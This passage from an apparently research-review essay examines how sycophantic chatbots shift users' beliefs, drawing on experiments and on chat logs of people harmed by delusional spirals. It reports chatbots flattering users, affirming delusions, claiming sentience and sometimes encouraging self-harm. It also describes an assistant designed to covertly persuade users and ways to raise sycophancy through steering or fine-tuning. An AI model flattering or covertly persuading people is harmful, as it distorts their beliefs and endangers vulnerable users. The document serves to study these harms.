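| $100, expected $100 | $600 and $400 | $500 and $500 | $600 and $400 | $200 |
| $200, expected $100 | $700 and $300 | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $300, expected $100 | $800 and $200 | $700 and $300 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $100, expected none | $600 and $400 | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |

If the investors expect exactly the slant they get, they recover the honest estimate and the flattery has no effect. Only slant beyond what they expected pushes them back towards their own leanings. In general, the gap changes by w × [2(β − β̄) − original gap].

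The model describes a single exchange, but it might extend to weeks of use. Users who learned how much their assistant flatters would correct for more of it and so develop tolerance, meaning that the same dose would affect them less. A sudden increase in flattery, such as the one in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would shift their beliefs until they had adjusted again.

The last row of the table is a problem for this explanation, because the investors in it suspect no slant and their choices converge anyway. In this model, choices converge whenever the unexpected slant is smaller than half the original gap. The convergence in the experiment therefore doesn't prove that people discounted the advice. They may have taken it at face value and moved closer because it contained useful information with a moderate slant.

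### Whether people really discount

Comparing experienced users with others gives better evidence that users discount flattery. After chats with the ordinary assistant, choices converged by 0.26 SD among participants who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 SD among the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users know better how much to discount.

If so, experience should have helped just as much with the more sycophantic assistant, because in the model, underestimating the slant by $50 produces the same error however large the slant is. With that assistant, though, each group converged by only about 0.03 SD. These estimates are too imprecise to reject the model. But frequent users also found the chats considerably more useful, so they may simply be better at getting information from an assistant.

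A more direct test is to tell people about the flattery and see whether they correct for it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real quarrel they'd had to a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The banner made them trust the chatbot a little less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 SD. It made them only 0.08 SD less sure that they were right (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03) and 0.06 SD more willing to repair the relationship (−0.05 to 0.17).

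If people had already been allowing for flattery, they would have learned nothing from the banner, and their trust in the chatbot should not have fallen. It did fall, so they seem to have changed their opinion of the chatbot but not of the quarrel. The intervals are consistent with a small correction, but the largest effect they include is about a third of the roughly 0.6 SD difference that Cheng and colleagues found between the effects of a defending chatbot and a condemning one on conviction.

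Users also vary in whether they expect flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, describes users who distrusted its praise and one who had been "deeply convinced" by it that a project would succeed.

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some users who allowed for sycophancy still became certain of a falsehood. This conflicts less than it seems to with Conlon and Schwardmann's discounting model, because Chandra and colleagues count the people who are badly misled, while Conlon and Schwardmann calculate an average. People can be right on average about how much assistants flatter even when those with an unusually flattering assistant are badly misled.

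The models also differ in what an agreeable reply contains. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, every message includes an honest estimate that a careful user can recover. In Batista and Griffiths's model, the sycophantic assistant only echoes the user's guess, so its reply contains no independent estimate. Which model is more realistic probably depends on the subject. An assistant knows much more than the user about tax brackets, but it has no independent knowledge of whether the user's sister meant to be rude.

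### What the experiment on decisions leaves open

People's confidence changed as well as their choices. Conlon and Schwardmann asked them how sure they were that the best answer lay on one side of a threshold rather than the other. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic assistant drove the confidence of people with opposite leanings apart by 0.12 SD, but the ordinary assistant did not. Their choices alone would not have shown that sycophancy made them surer of their original leaning.

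The comparison with no chat tests whether people decide better with an assistant than without one. A dose-response trial would measure the effect of the sycophancy itself, and the better comparison for that is between the two assistants. Raising the imbalance in arguments from 29 to 59 points reduced convergence by 0.18 SD. If the relationship were linear, an assistant with no imbalance would have produced about 0.39 SD of convergence, nearly twice as much as the ordinary one. This is only an extrapolation, because no participant talked to such an assistant, but it shows how ordinary sycophancy could be doing harm even though the advice as a whole does good.

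Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested something closer to an even-handed assistant. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The unmodified version was already agreeable, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 55% for a version that put accuracy ahead of agreement. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the unmodified one. This fits the idea that an ordinary assistant mainly spares people doubts they might otherwise have had.

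The decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were also unlike the cases that cause most concern. Participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, and few probably cared much about how to divide $3. On tasks with a moral element, convergence was only 0.07 SD, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero or from the result on other tasks. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when people's identity is involved, as the experiments on quarrels and politics suggest.

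Demand for flattery may vary in the same way. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. But when people discussed personal dilemmas in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most chose a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

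The experiment also provides little evidence about repetition. Each person had six or seven chats, and the effect did not change noticeably from the first task to the tenth. But every chat was about a new problem, so no one had an assistant agree with the same belief twice.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did study the same people for weeks. They built an assistant with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it largely for their own purposes. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead pay participants to discuss a set topic. The voters spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant.

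They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. For 1,422 people, the assistant covertly argued against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was instructed to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where there was a natural opening. Another 1,106 people had an unmodified assistant throughout. The remaining 632 also had an unmodified assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

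Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 SD in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Hardly anyone received eight weeks of persuasion, so those figures don't show that such persuasion is feeble. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income at some point, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economic news story and some suggested conversation topics, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and did not always argue its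 side when it did. By the researchers' stricter count, the average person had 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued against their view. Its remarks about basic income were typically about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The low dose also makes the weekly results weak evidence against accumulation. In seven surveys during the eight weeks, the estimated effect stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 SD and showed no clear rise. But for more than half the period, most of the covert group had not yet been exposed at all, so no effect could have accumulated in them during that time.

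The argument's rarity is only part of the explanation, because it had little effect even on people who encountered it. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of having at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people who had one because of their assignment, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A brief aside during a chat about household bills evidently has a much smaller effect than a discussion of the subject itself.

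Velez and colleagues also looked for a dose-response relationship. They used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the bottom third, but their attitudes moved no more. That range of doses is narrow, though, and the confidence interval allows for an added effect of up to 0.038 SD per standard deviation of predicted exposure, more than the whole average effect.

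### When everyone discussed the topic

A smaller experiment on the same platform gives an idea of what covert persuasion can do when the assistant has many opportunities to attempt it. In the third week of the settling-in period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant argued to half of the 4,423 people enrolled that social media benefits mental health, without revealing that it had instructions to do so. It gave the other half a balanced account.

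The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in later surveys, and 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, by about nine weeks. This decline roughly fits an effect that halves about every four weeks, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a half-life. The researchers did not preregister this analysis.

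This is arguably the more relevant result for sycophancy, because a sycophantic assistant also gives a one-sided selection of facts on a subject the user is already discussing. However, a sycophantic assistant takes whichever side the user is on, while the assistant in this study argued for the same position with everybody.

### Whether sycophancy needs an opening

A sycophantic assistant has more opportunities to influence users than one that promotes basic income, because it can agree with any opinion, plan or feeling they express, while the other has to wait until they mention a related subject such as jobs or money. It is also less likely to put people off, because agreement gives them less reason for suspicion. Even the restrained arguments about basic income made people 0.13 SD more inclined to think that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using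 it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many participants described the chatbot that flattered them as objective. Flattery could therefore have a larger effect in eight weeks than the 0.034 SD from the covert campaign.

Still, an assistant has little to agree with when a user asks it to translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet, which limits the openings for sycophancy. How often users meet sycophancy also depends on what one counts. Someone who has ten conversations a week and seeks personal guidance in two of them would have 16 guidance conversations over eight weeks. At the 9% rate that Anthropic found for Claude, one or two of those would be sycophantic. That is about as rare as the arguments against people's views on basic income.

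Sycophancy looks much more common if it includes a slanted choice of arguments. On 28 of the 30 tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann used, most of the ordinary assistant's arguments favoured the user's leaning. By this broader definition, nearly every request for advice exposes the user to a small dose, even if blatant flattery is rare in ordinary use. A trial that delivered only blatant flattery would show little about the effects of this milder slant.

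The effect on a belief can also accumulate only if the doses concern that same belief. Sixteen requests for advice on sixteen subjects would nudge sixteen beliefs once each. Many people may never discuss any one opinion with an assistant often enough for repetition to matter, but someone with a long feud, a business idea or a theory of the universe might discuss little else. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations of people who had become absorbed in this way, and found that the chatbots told users that they or their ideas were of grand significance in 37.5% of messages. Those users had plenty of exposure, but the logs come from cases that went badly, so they can't be used to estimate how common such use is.

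## The case that an average effect hides the people most at risk

An agreeable assistant might barely affect most users but badly affect a few. Suppose flattery moves 1% of users by 2 SD, enough to turn a passing suspicion into a firm belief, and moves nobody else. The average effect is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 SD, smaller than the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks of covert persuasion. The average would be the same if flattery moved every user by 0.02 SD, which would probably harm nobody. So we can't tell from a small average whether anyone was seriously harmed.

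Some people have certainly come to serious harm while using chatbots, but it is much harder to say how often this happens and how much of the harm agreeableness causes.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them, or through journalists who had investigated their stories.

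The logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers read samples and defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious or a user expressing suicidal thoughts. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label the messages with these codes. On a test sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, although agreement on one code was little better than chance.

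The paper puts the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that merely summarised what the user had said, so they are on the high side. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. One of the 19 users died by suicide, and users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in about 56% of those 69 cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

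Logs chosen because they ended in harm can't be used to estimate how common that harm is or to determine what caused it. Moore and colleagues kept only logs with signs of delusion and had none from equally heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots flatter those users just as much, flattery alone doesn't explain who became deluded. Patterns within the logs are also ambiguous. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express it.

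*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models how beliefs developed in the chats of 19 users with severe delusions, and finds that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs. This supports a feedback loop, but doesn't show what these users would have believed without a chatbot.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports of harm that users, relatives and friends sent to the Human Line Project. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so the low share of all reports that mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder (5.9%) is weak evidence that people with no such history are at risk. Among the 95 people who reported on themselves, 8.4%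 mentioned a psychotic disorder and 55% mentioned some psychiatric diagnosis.

Where reports gave a date, the harm had mostly begun between April and September 2025, during or after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT also gained memory across chats that April, and that the number of people using chatbots was growing.

### How often ordinary conversations reinforce false beliefs

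Researchers can estimate a rate only from conversations or people they did not select for harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from about a week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, and rated these as severe if the assistant confirmed a delusion or made information up. They also looked for signs that the user had adopted the distorted belief, such as acting on it.

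Three other sources measured related things. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often Claude's advice was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for cases where chatbot use seemed to have worsened psychotic symptoms.

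| Source | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Anthropic | Conversations seeking guidance on spirituality in which Claude was sycophantic | 38% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% |
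| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychotic symptoms chatbot use seemed to have worsened | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) |

At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion. Distortion came more often from sycophantic validation than from invented facts. In some severe cases, Claude assured people that they were prophets or gods, so the high rate of sycophancy about spirituality is worrying. Anthropic acknowledges, though, that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

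About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. This pattern would fit a minority of users bearing most of the risk. However, the same AI model judged both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, so a mistake about one could have affected the other.

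A rate per conversation is hard to convert into a number of people. Suppose every user has ten conversations a week. If severe conversations happened to users at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If they happened only to people whose conversations are severe half the time, just 0.15% of users would have any, and each would have about 260 a year. Sharma and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these possibilities because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts.

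OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is a share of users. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the figure would be about 630,000 people a week. But many of them might have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, and others may have been flagged without having any. OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, it will flag about 100 healthy people for every sick one.

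The Vanderbilt figure is closer to a count of harm, but it probably misses cases. Lee (2026) points out in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?") that chatbot use may go unrecorded if nobody asks the patient about it. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified the patient's existing distorted ideas. It seemed to set off symptoms in someone without any in only 3 cases. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 patients who used chatbots in everyday ways. The groups are tiny, but the difference suggests that some patients run a much higher risk than others.

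### What a trial without serious events can rule out

Suppose 2,000 people use a flattering assistant for eight weeks and none of them has a serious event, such as a psychotic episode. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/2,000 = 0.15%

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, so the same shortcut works for any large group without events. Among a billion users, a risk of 0.15% would mean 1.5 million serious events in eight weeks, and the trial's result would be consistent with either that number or none.

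If only half of the 2,000 used the flattering assistant, the limit would double to 0.3%. Lowering it to 0.013%, the rate in the Vanderbilt records, would require about 23,000 people to use the flattering assistant with no events. The limit also applies only to people like those in the trial, so if the researchers exclude anyone with a history of psychosis, the trial won't measure the risk to people with that history.

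In a trial that large, some people would have an episode whichever assistant they used, so the researchers would have to compare rates between groups. They would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 0.05% to 0.10%. Only an AI company could easily reach that many. A smaller trial can still measure milder changes, such as growing certainty, and test whether they are much larger in some people than in others.

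### Telling a strong responder from a noisy one

Picking out the people whose beliefs changed most does not reliably identify those who are susceptible when each person gives only one rating before the trial and one after. Suppose people's confidence in a plan varies from one rating to the next with an SD of 10 points, for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and flattery raises everyone's confidence by exactly 4 points. The change between two ratings then has an SD of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and about 13% of people will rise by more than 20 points, compared with about 8% without any flattery. Those 13% look like strong responders, but flattery affected them no more than anyone else.

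Daza (2026) explains in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* that a treatment's effect on one person is the difference between that person's outcomes with and without it. Researchers can observe only one of those outcomes at any given time, so most trials average over people. An N-of-1 trial instead averages over time, by repeatedly assigning the same person at random to the treatment or the comparison.

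Daza and colleagues studied on themselves how short sleep affects blood sugar. Each of eight three-day periods began with either a normal night or one of at most four hours' sleep, followed by two normal nights. Only one participant provided enough data. Short sleep at first seemed to raise that person's blood sugar slightly, but the researchers could no longer detect the effect after revising their statistical model. Even eight periods may be too few to establish a small effect in one person.

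A chatbot trial could randomly switch one person's assistant between flattering and neutral each week for sixteen weeks. Each week would need a new topic to limit carryover. The trial would measure how far a week of flattery sways that person, but not what happens when an assistant supports the same belief for months.

A mixed model can combine such data from many people:

rating = (a + uᵢ) + (b + vᵢ) × dose + error

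Here a is the average rating at zero dose and b is the average effect of one unit of dose. For person i, uᵢ and vᵢ are the differences from those averages, so b + vᵢ is the effect of one unit of dose on that person. If b were close to zero but vᵢ varied widely, the average would hide large individual effects. To estimate vᵢ directly, researchers have to test each person at more than one dose. In a parallel-group trial, they can estimate how fast each person's belief changes from week to week, but not how much of that change the dose caused. They can only check whether these rates of change vary more in the flattered group than in the control group.

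The model also moves each person's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the data are noisier. Suppose the true effect of flattery varies between people with an SD of 5 points, and ratings are as noisy as before. If someone's measured effect is 20 points above average after one flattering and one neutral week, the model estimates a true effect about 2 points above average. If the measured effect is still 20 points above average after eight such pairs of weeks, the estimate is 10 points above average.

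### Whether researchers can predict who is at risk

To test whether a particular group is more susceptible, researchers can name the group in advance and add an interaction term:

change = β₀ + β₁ × flattery + β₂ × subgroup + β₃ × (flattery × subgroup) + error

β₁ is the effect of flattery on people outside the subgroup, and β₃ is the extra effect on people inside it. Researchers should name the subgroup beforehand because, if they test 20 irrelevant traits at the usual 5% threshold, they can expect one to look important by chance.

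A model that omits the interaction between subgroup and carryover can completely hide a difference between subgroups. Ren, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated crossover trials in *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects*, including some with carryover in one subgroup and none in the other. Without the interaction, the model gave one pooled estimate of carryover that described neither subgroup.

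Small subgroups are hard to study even with the right statistical model. If 5% of 2,000 participants belong to the subgroup, and half of them get the flattering assistant, the researchers are comparing 50 people with 50 others, too few to reliably detect an extra effect of 0.3 SD.

The longest experiment on sycophancy so far gives this view little support. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 people for three weeks and included tests, planned in advance, of whether sycophancy had larger effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. None of these traits made a detectable difference to any of the main outcomes. The result for social networks is particularly relevant because isolation could plausibly lead someone to depend on a chatbot's opinion.

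However, the study probably included very few vulnerable people. The researchers recruited adults from an online panel to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on mental health. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, the whole sample would include about one person with signs of psychosis or mania, and the quarter or so who had the sycophantic assistant would probably include none. The study could also have missed differences between people that none of the chosen traits predicted. The researchers had planned to estimate a separate slope over time for each person, but the weekly models they reported used a single slope for each group.

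This reply is reasonable, but someone could use it to dismiss any trial that finds no effect. People who think a minority bears the risk could make their view easier to test by specifying beforehand who is in that minority. Researchers could then recruit enough of the people at milder risk for a negative result to be informative.

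## How to set a dose of agreeableness and measure a change in belief

All three views predict how beliefs change as agreeableness increases. To test them, researchers need assistants that differ in agreeableness by a known amount and as little as possible in everything else. They also need measures that detect small changes in belief without causing any.

### Four ways to set the dose

Researchers can set a dose with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), with fine-tuning (further training on examples of the style they want) or by rewriting the model's replies before the user reads them. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a learned direction to its activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word.

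| Method | How finely researchers can grade it | Whether users can talk the model out of it | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few rough steps, set by wording | Probably most easily, because the model weighs its instructions against the user's requests | Formality, length, choice of facts |
| Fine-tuning | One step for each saved version of the model | Less easily, because there is no instruction to override | Accuracy |
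| Rewriting replies | One step for each version of the rewriting instructions | Only by changing the reply that goes into the rewriting | Little, if the content stays the same |
| Steering | Continuously, until the replies break down | Probably least easily, because the push continues whatever the user writes | Agreement with true statements |

System prompts are an easy way to set an assistant's agreeableness, and they work with any commercial model. Sun and Wang, for example, told GPT-4o either to give supporters of driverless cars only the benefits and sceptics only the risks, or to give everyone both. But words such as "slightly" and "very" don't specify an exact amount of agreeableness. Naveed and Fain tested one mildly and one strongly sycophantic prompt, and neither significantly changed users' ratings of respect, satisfaction or trust compared with the unmodified assistant.

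To fine-tune models for warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, then trained five models on the rewrites. The models' warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off. Researchers could save versions of a model during training and use them as graded doses. They should grade the doses by measured warmth rather than by number of passes, because a model trained for ten passes is hardly warmer than one trained for two.

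The preprint of that study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the rewriting instructions. GPT-4o had to preserve every factual detail and add little length, but write as if to a trusted friend, with reassurance and an inclusive "we". In a trial, a second model could apply similar instructions to each reply in a live chat. This method suits warmth and expressed confidence, which needn't alter the substance of a reply, but works badly for sycophancy, because endorsing the candle seller's plan takes different content from questioning it. Even the warmth instructions required GPT-4o to validate people's feelings, which is a step towards sycophancy.

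Steering offers the finest control. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, recorded the activations of a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, just before it agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion. Subtracting the average for agreement from the average for disagreement gave a direction, v, which Buchan then added at different strengths, α:

new activations = old activations + α × v

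On topics where the unsteered model was sycophantic (it agreed with both cat lovers and dog lovers, for example), it endorsed the user's opinion 93% of the time. With steering, the rate fell below 50% at α = 0.5, to 33% at α = 1 and to 9% at α = 2. At α = 4, the output started to collapse. A researcher could choose any dose up to about α = 2, but equal increases in α would not change agreement by equal amounts.

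The steering also made the model about a fifth less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Its effect varied by topic. On the ethics of zoos, the effect was only a third of what Buchan had predicted from other topics, so one setting can produce different amounts of agreement in different conversations. Buchan tested only reductions in agreement, but a trial would also need increases. Researchers outside an AI company would need a model whose internal activations they can access.

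### Assigned, delivered and perceived dose

The assigned dose is the agreeableness setting a person is randomly given. The delivered dose is how agreeable the replies to that person were, and the perceived dose is how agreeable the person found them. Suppose two people get the same strongly sycophantic assistant. One discusses a feud with her sister and receives forty flattering replies in a week, which she takes as fair comment. The other asks for recipes and receives two flattering replies, which he finds absurd. Her delivered dose is much higher than his, but she may report a lower perceived dose.

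Researchers can check the delivered dose by scoring samples of the replies, but testing only one side of a topic may mislead them. Buchan's model had a stable preference for books over films. It agreed 90% of the time when the user said books were better and mostly disagreed when the user took the opposite view. The first result alone would have looked sycophantic. Testing both sides of each topic before a trial would show on which topics sycophancy could change the model's answers.

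Users may also fail to notice a dose. When Sun and Wang piloted their prompts, people rated the complimentary assistant 5.22 out of 7 on qualities such as "warm" and "complimentary", and the neutral one 4.52. In the main experiment, with 224 people, the ratings were 4.97 and 4.81. Sun and Wang report that gap as statistically significant, but it is only about as large as the standard error implied by their figures, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Either way, people rated the two assistants almost the same, so if compliments had no effect in this experiment, that could be because people hardly noticed a difference.

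The main analysis should still compare people by assigned dose, because only the dose was randomized. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, choices converged less in task-assistant pairings where the assistant was more sycophantic. That looks like a dose-response relationship, but the tasks also differed in other ways that could explain part of it.

### Two scales for checking a dose

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, grade replies by how far they validate the user's view. These invented replies to the candle seller illustrate the levels:

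| Level | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0. Critical | "Twelve sales to friends prove very little. Resigning now would be a mistake." |
| 1. Neutral | "Some people start a business full time and others keep their job at first. Both have costs." |
| 2. Affirmative | "Twelve sales is a nice start, and it makes sense to want more. Try selling to strangers before you resign." |
| 3. Sycophantic | "You have a real talent for this, and you're right to back yourself." |
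| 4. Hyper-sycophantic | "This is visionary. Anyone who doubts you simply lacks your instinct for business." |

Yu and Rau asked 501 people to read about personal conflicts and 502 to read about conflicts at work, each followed by a reply at one of the five levels. Participants rated the replies on six statements, such as that the assistant "over-validated my perspective". The six ratings agreed closely enough to form a single score (reliability 0.94). This score rose with the intended level, and especially steeply between affirmative and sycophantic, so the levels are in the right order but not evenly spaced. Average ratings would therefore make a better horizontal axis for a dose-response curve than the numbers 0 to 4, which could give the curve the wrong shape.

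Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth also peaked at the affirmative level in most cases, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies. An experiment with only two levels could not have found these patterns. Yu and Rau didn't measure beliefs, so it remains open whether people who distrust extreme flattery are also less persuaded by it.

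The other scale separates kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed its eight items with 877 people, who read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Three items cover uncritical agreement, three cover obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and two cover excitement. In one of their studies, readers rated a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic 2.32 SD higher overall than one instructed to challenge the user, but only 0.46 SD higher on excitement.

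The overall score had almost no correlation with trust (−0.08), but it combined two opposite relationships. Readers trusted chatbots less if the chatbots seemed obsequious (−0.26) and more if the chatbots seemed excited (0.24). Researchers who use the scale should therefore report its parts separately.

AI models can cheaply rate thousands of replies on both scales, but they exaggerate the differences. On Rehani and colleagues' five-point scale, human readers rated the two chatbots 1.0 to 1.4 points apart, while three AI models rated them 2.0 to 2.4 points apart. AI ratings are good enough to show whether an assistant has drifted during a trial, but not how strong the dose feels to a person.

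Asking users every week whether the assistant flatters them would soon reveal what the trial is about. It would be safer to show transcripts to separate raters, with users' permission, and ask the users themselves only at the end.

### Why the three traits are hard to separate

Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer also made them less accurate. To check whether warmth was responsible, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original's to 3 points higher, depending on the model and test, so further training alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but warmth training still raised the error rate by 7 points after adjusting for length. The warm models mostly did as well as the originals on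 standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The gap in errors between warm and original models grew from 7.4 points on plain questions to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In a trial, people who confide in a warm assistant when they feel low might therefore receive both more comfort and more misinformation. Telling a model to be warm in a system prompt, without any training, reduced accuracy less and less consistently.

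One possible reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and models learn this from human conversations. The traits also seem to be linked inside models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) cites Shah and colleagues, who found correlations of up to 0.87 between the agreeableness of a model's persona and its sycophancy. It also cites Vennemeyer and colleagues, who argue that sycophancy has several components, each with its own direction in the model's activations. If so, steering might eventually separate them.

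Users may react to the combination of an assistant's traits even when each trait is varied independently. Sun and Wang tested this with a two-by-two experiment in which the assistant either adapted to the user's opinion of driverless cars or stayed balanced, and was either complimentary or neutral in tone. About 56 users chatted with each version for about six minutes.

| Assistant | How authentic it seemed (1 to 7) | Users whose attitude stayed the same or strengthened |
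|---|---|---|
| Adapts, complimentary | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Adapts, neutral tone | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Balanced, complimentary | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Balanced, neutral tone | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreement made the complimentary assistant seem 0.48 points less authentic and the neutral one 0.38 points more authentic. Averaging over tone would have shown almost no effect of agreement. The neutral tone may make agreement look like an independent judgement. One participant who had talked to the neutral, adaptive version thought it agreed because the participant had made good points.

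The experiment provides much less evidence about beliefs. Attitudes did not change significantly overall, and the last column counts people whose attitudes stayed the same as well as those who became more extreme. With groups this small, the differences in that column could also be due to chance.

A trial of sycophancy should therefore include more than one tone, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Testing four levels of each of the three traits would require 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 groups. Testing four levels of sycophancy in a warm and a neutral tone, with expressed confidence held constant, would require only eight.

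### Grading how sure the assistant sounds

Expressed confidence is easier to vary on its own, because a reply can be made more hedged or more emphatic without changing its answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite plain replies with hedges such as "it is not clear" or emphatic words such as "undoubtedly". Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading a reply.

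On average, people moved towards the reply's position by 10.6 points when it was hedged, 15.6 when it was plain and 13.2 when it was emphatic. Plain replies also made people more likely to change sides than hedged replies did, while emphatic replies had no detectable effect on this. Emphatic replies seem to shift beliefs less than plain ones, but Wu and colleagues compared each only with hedged replies, so this drop is less certain than the rise from hedged to plain.

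Participants misread which side the reply was on in 9.8% of cases. They moved away from its real position in 75% of those cases, compared with 13% of the cases where they read it correctly. Without a comprehension check, these people would seem to be resisting the assistant, when many were probably following what they thought it had said.

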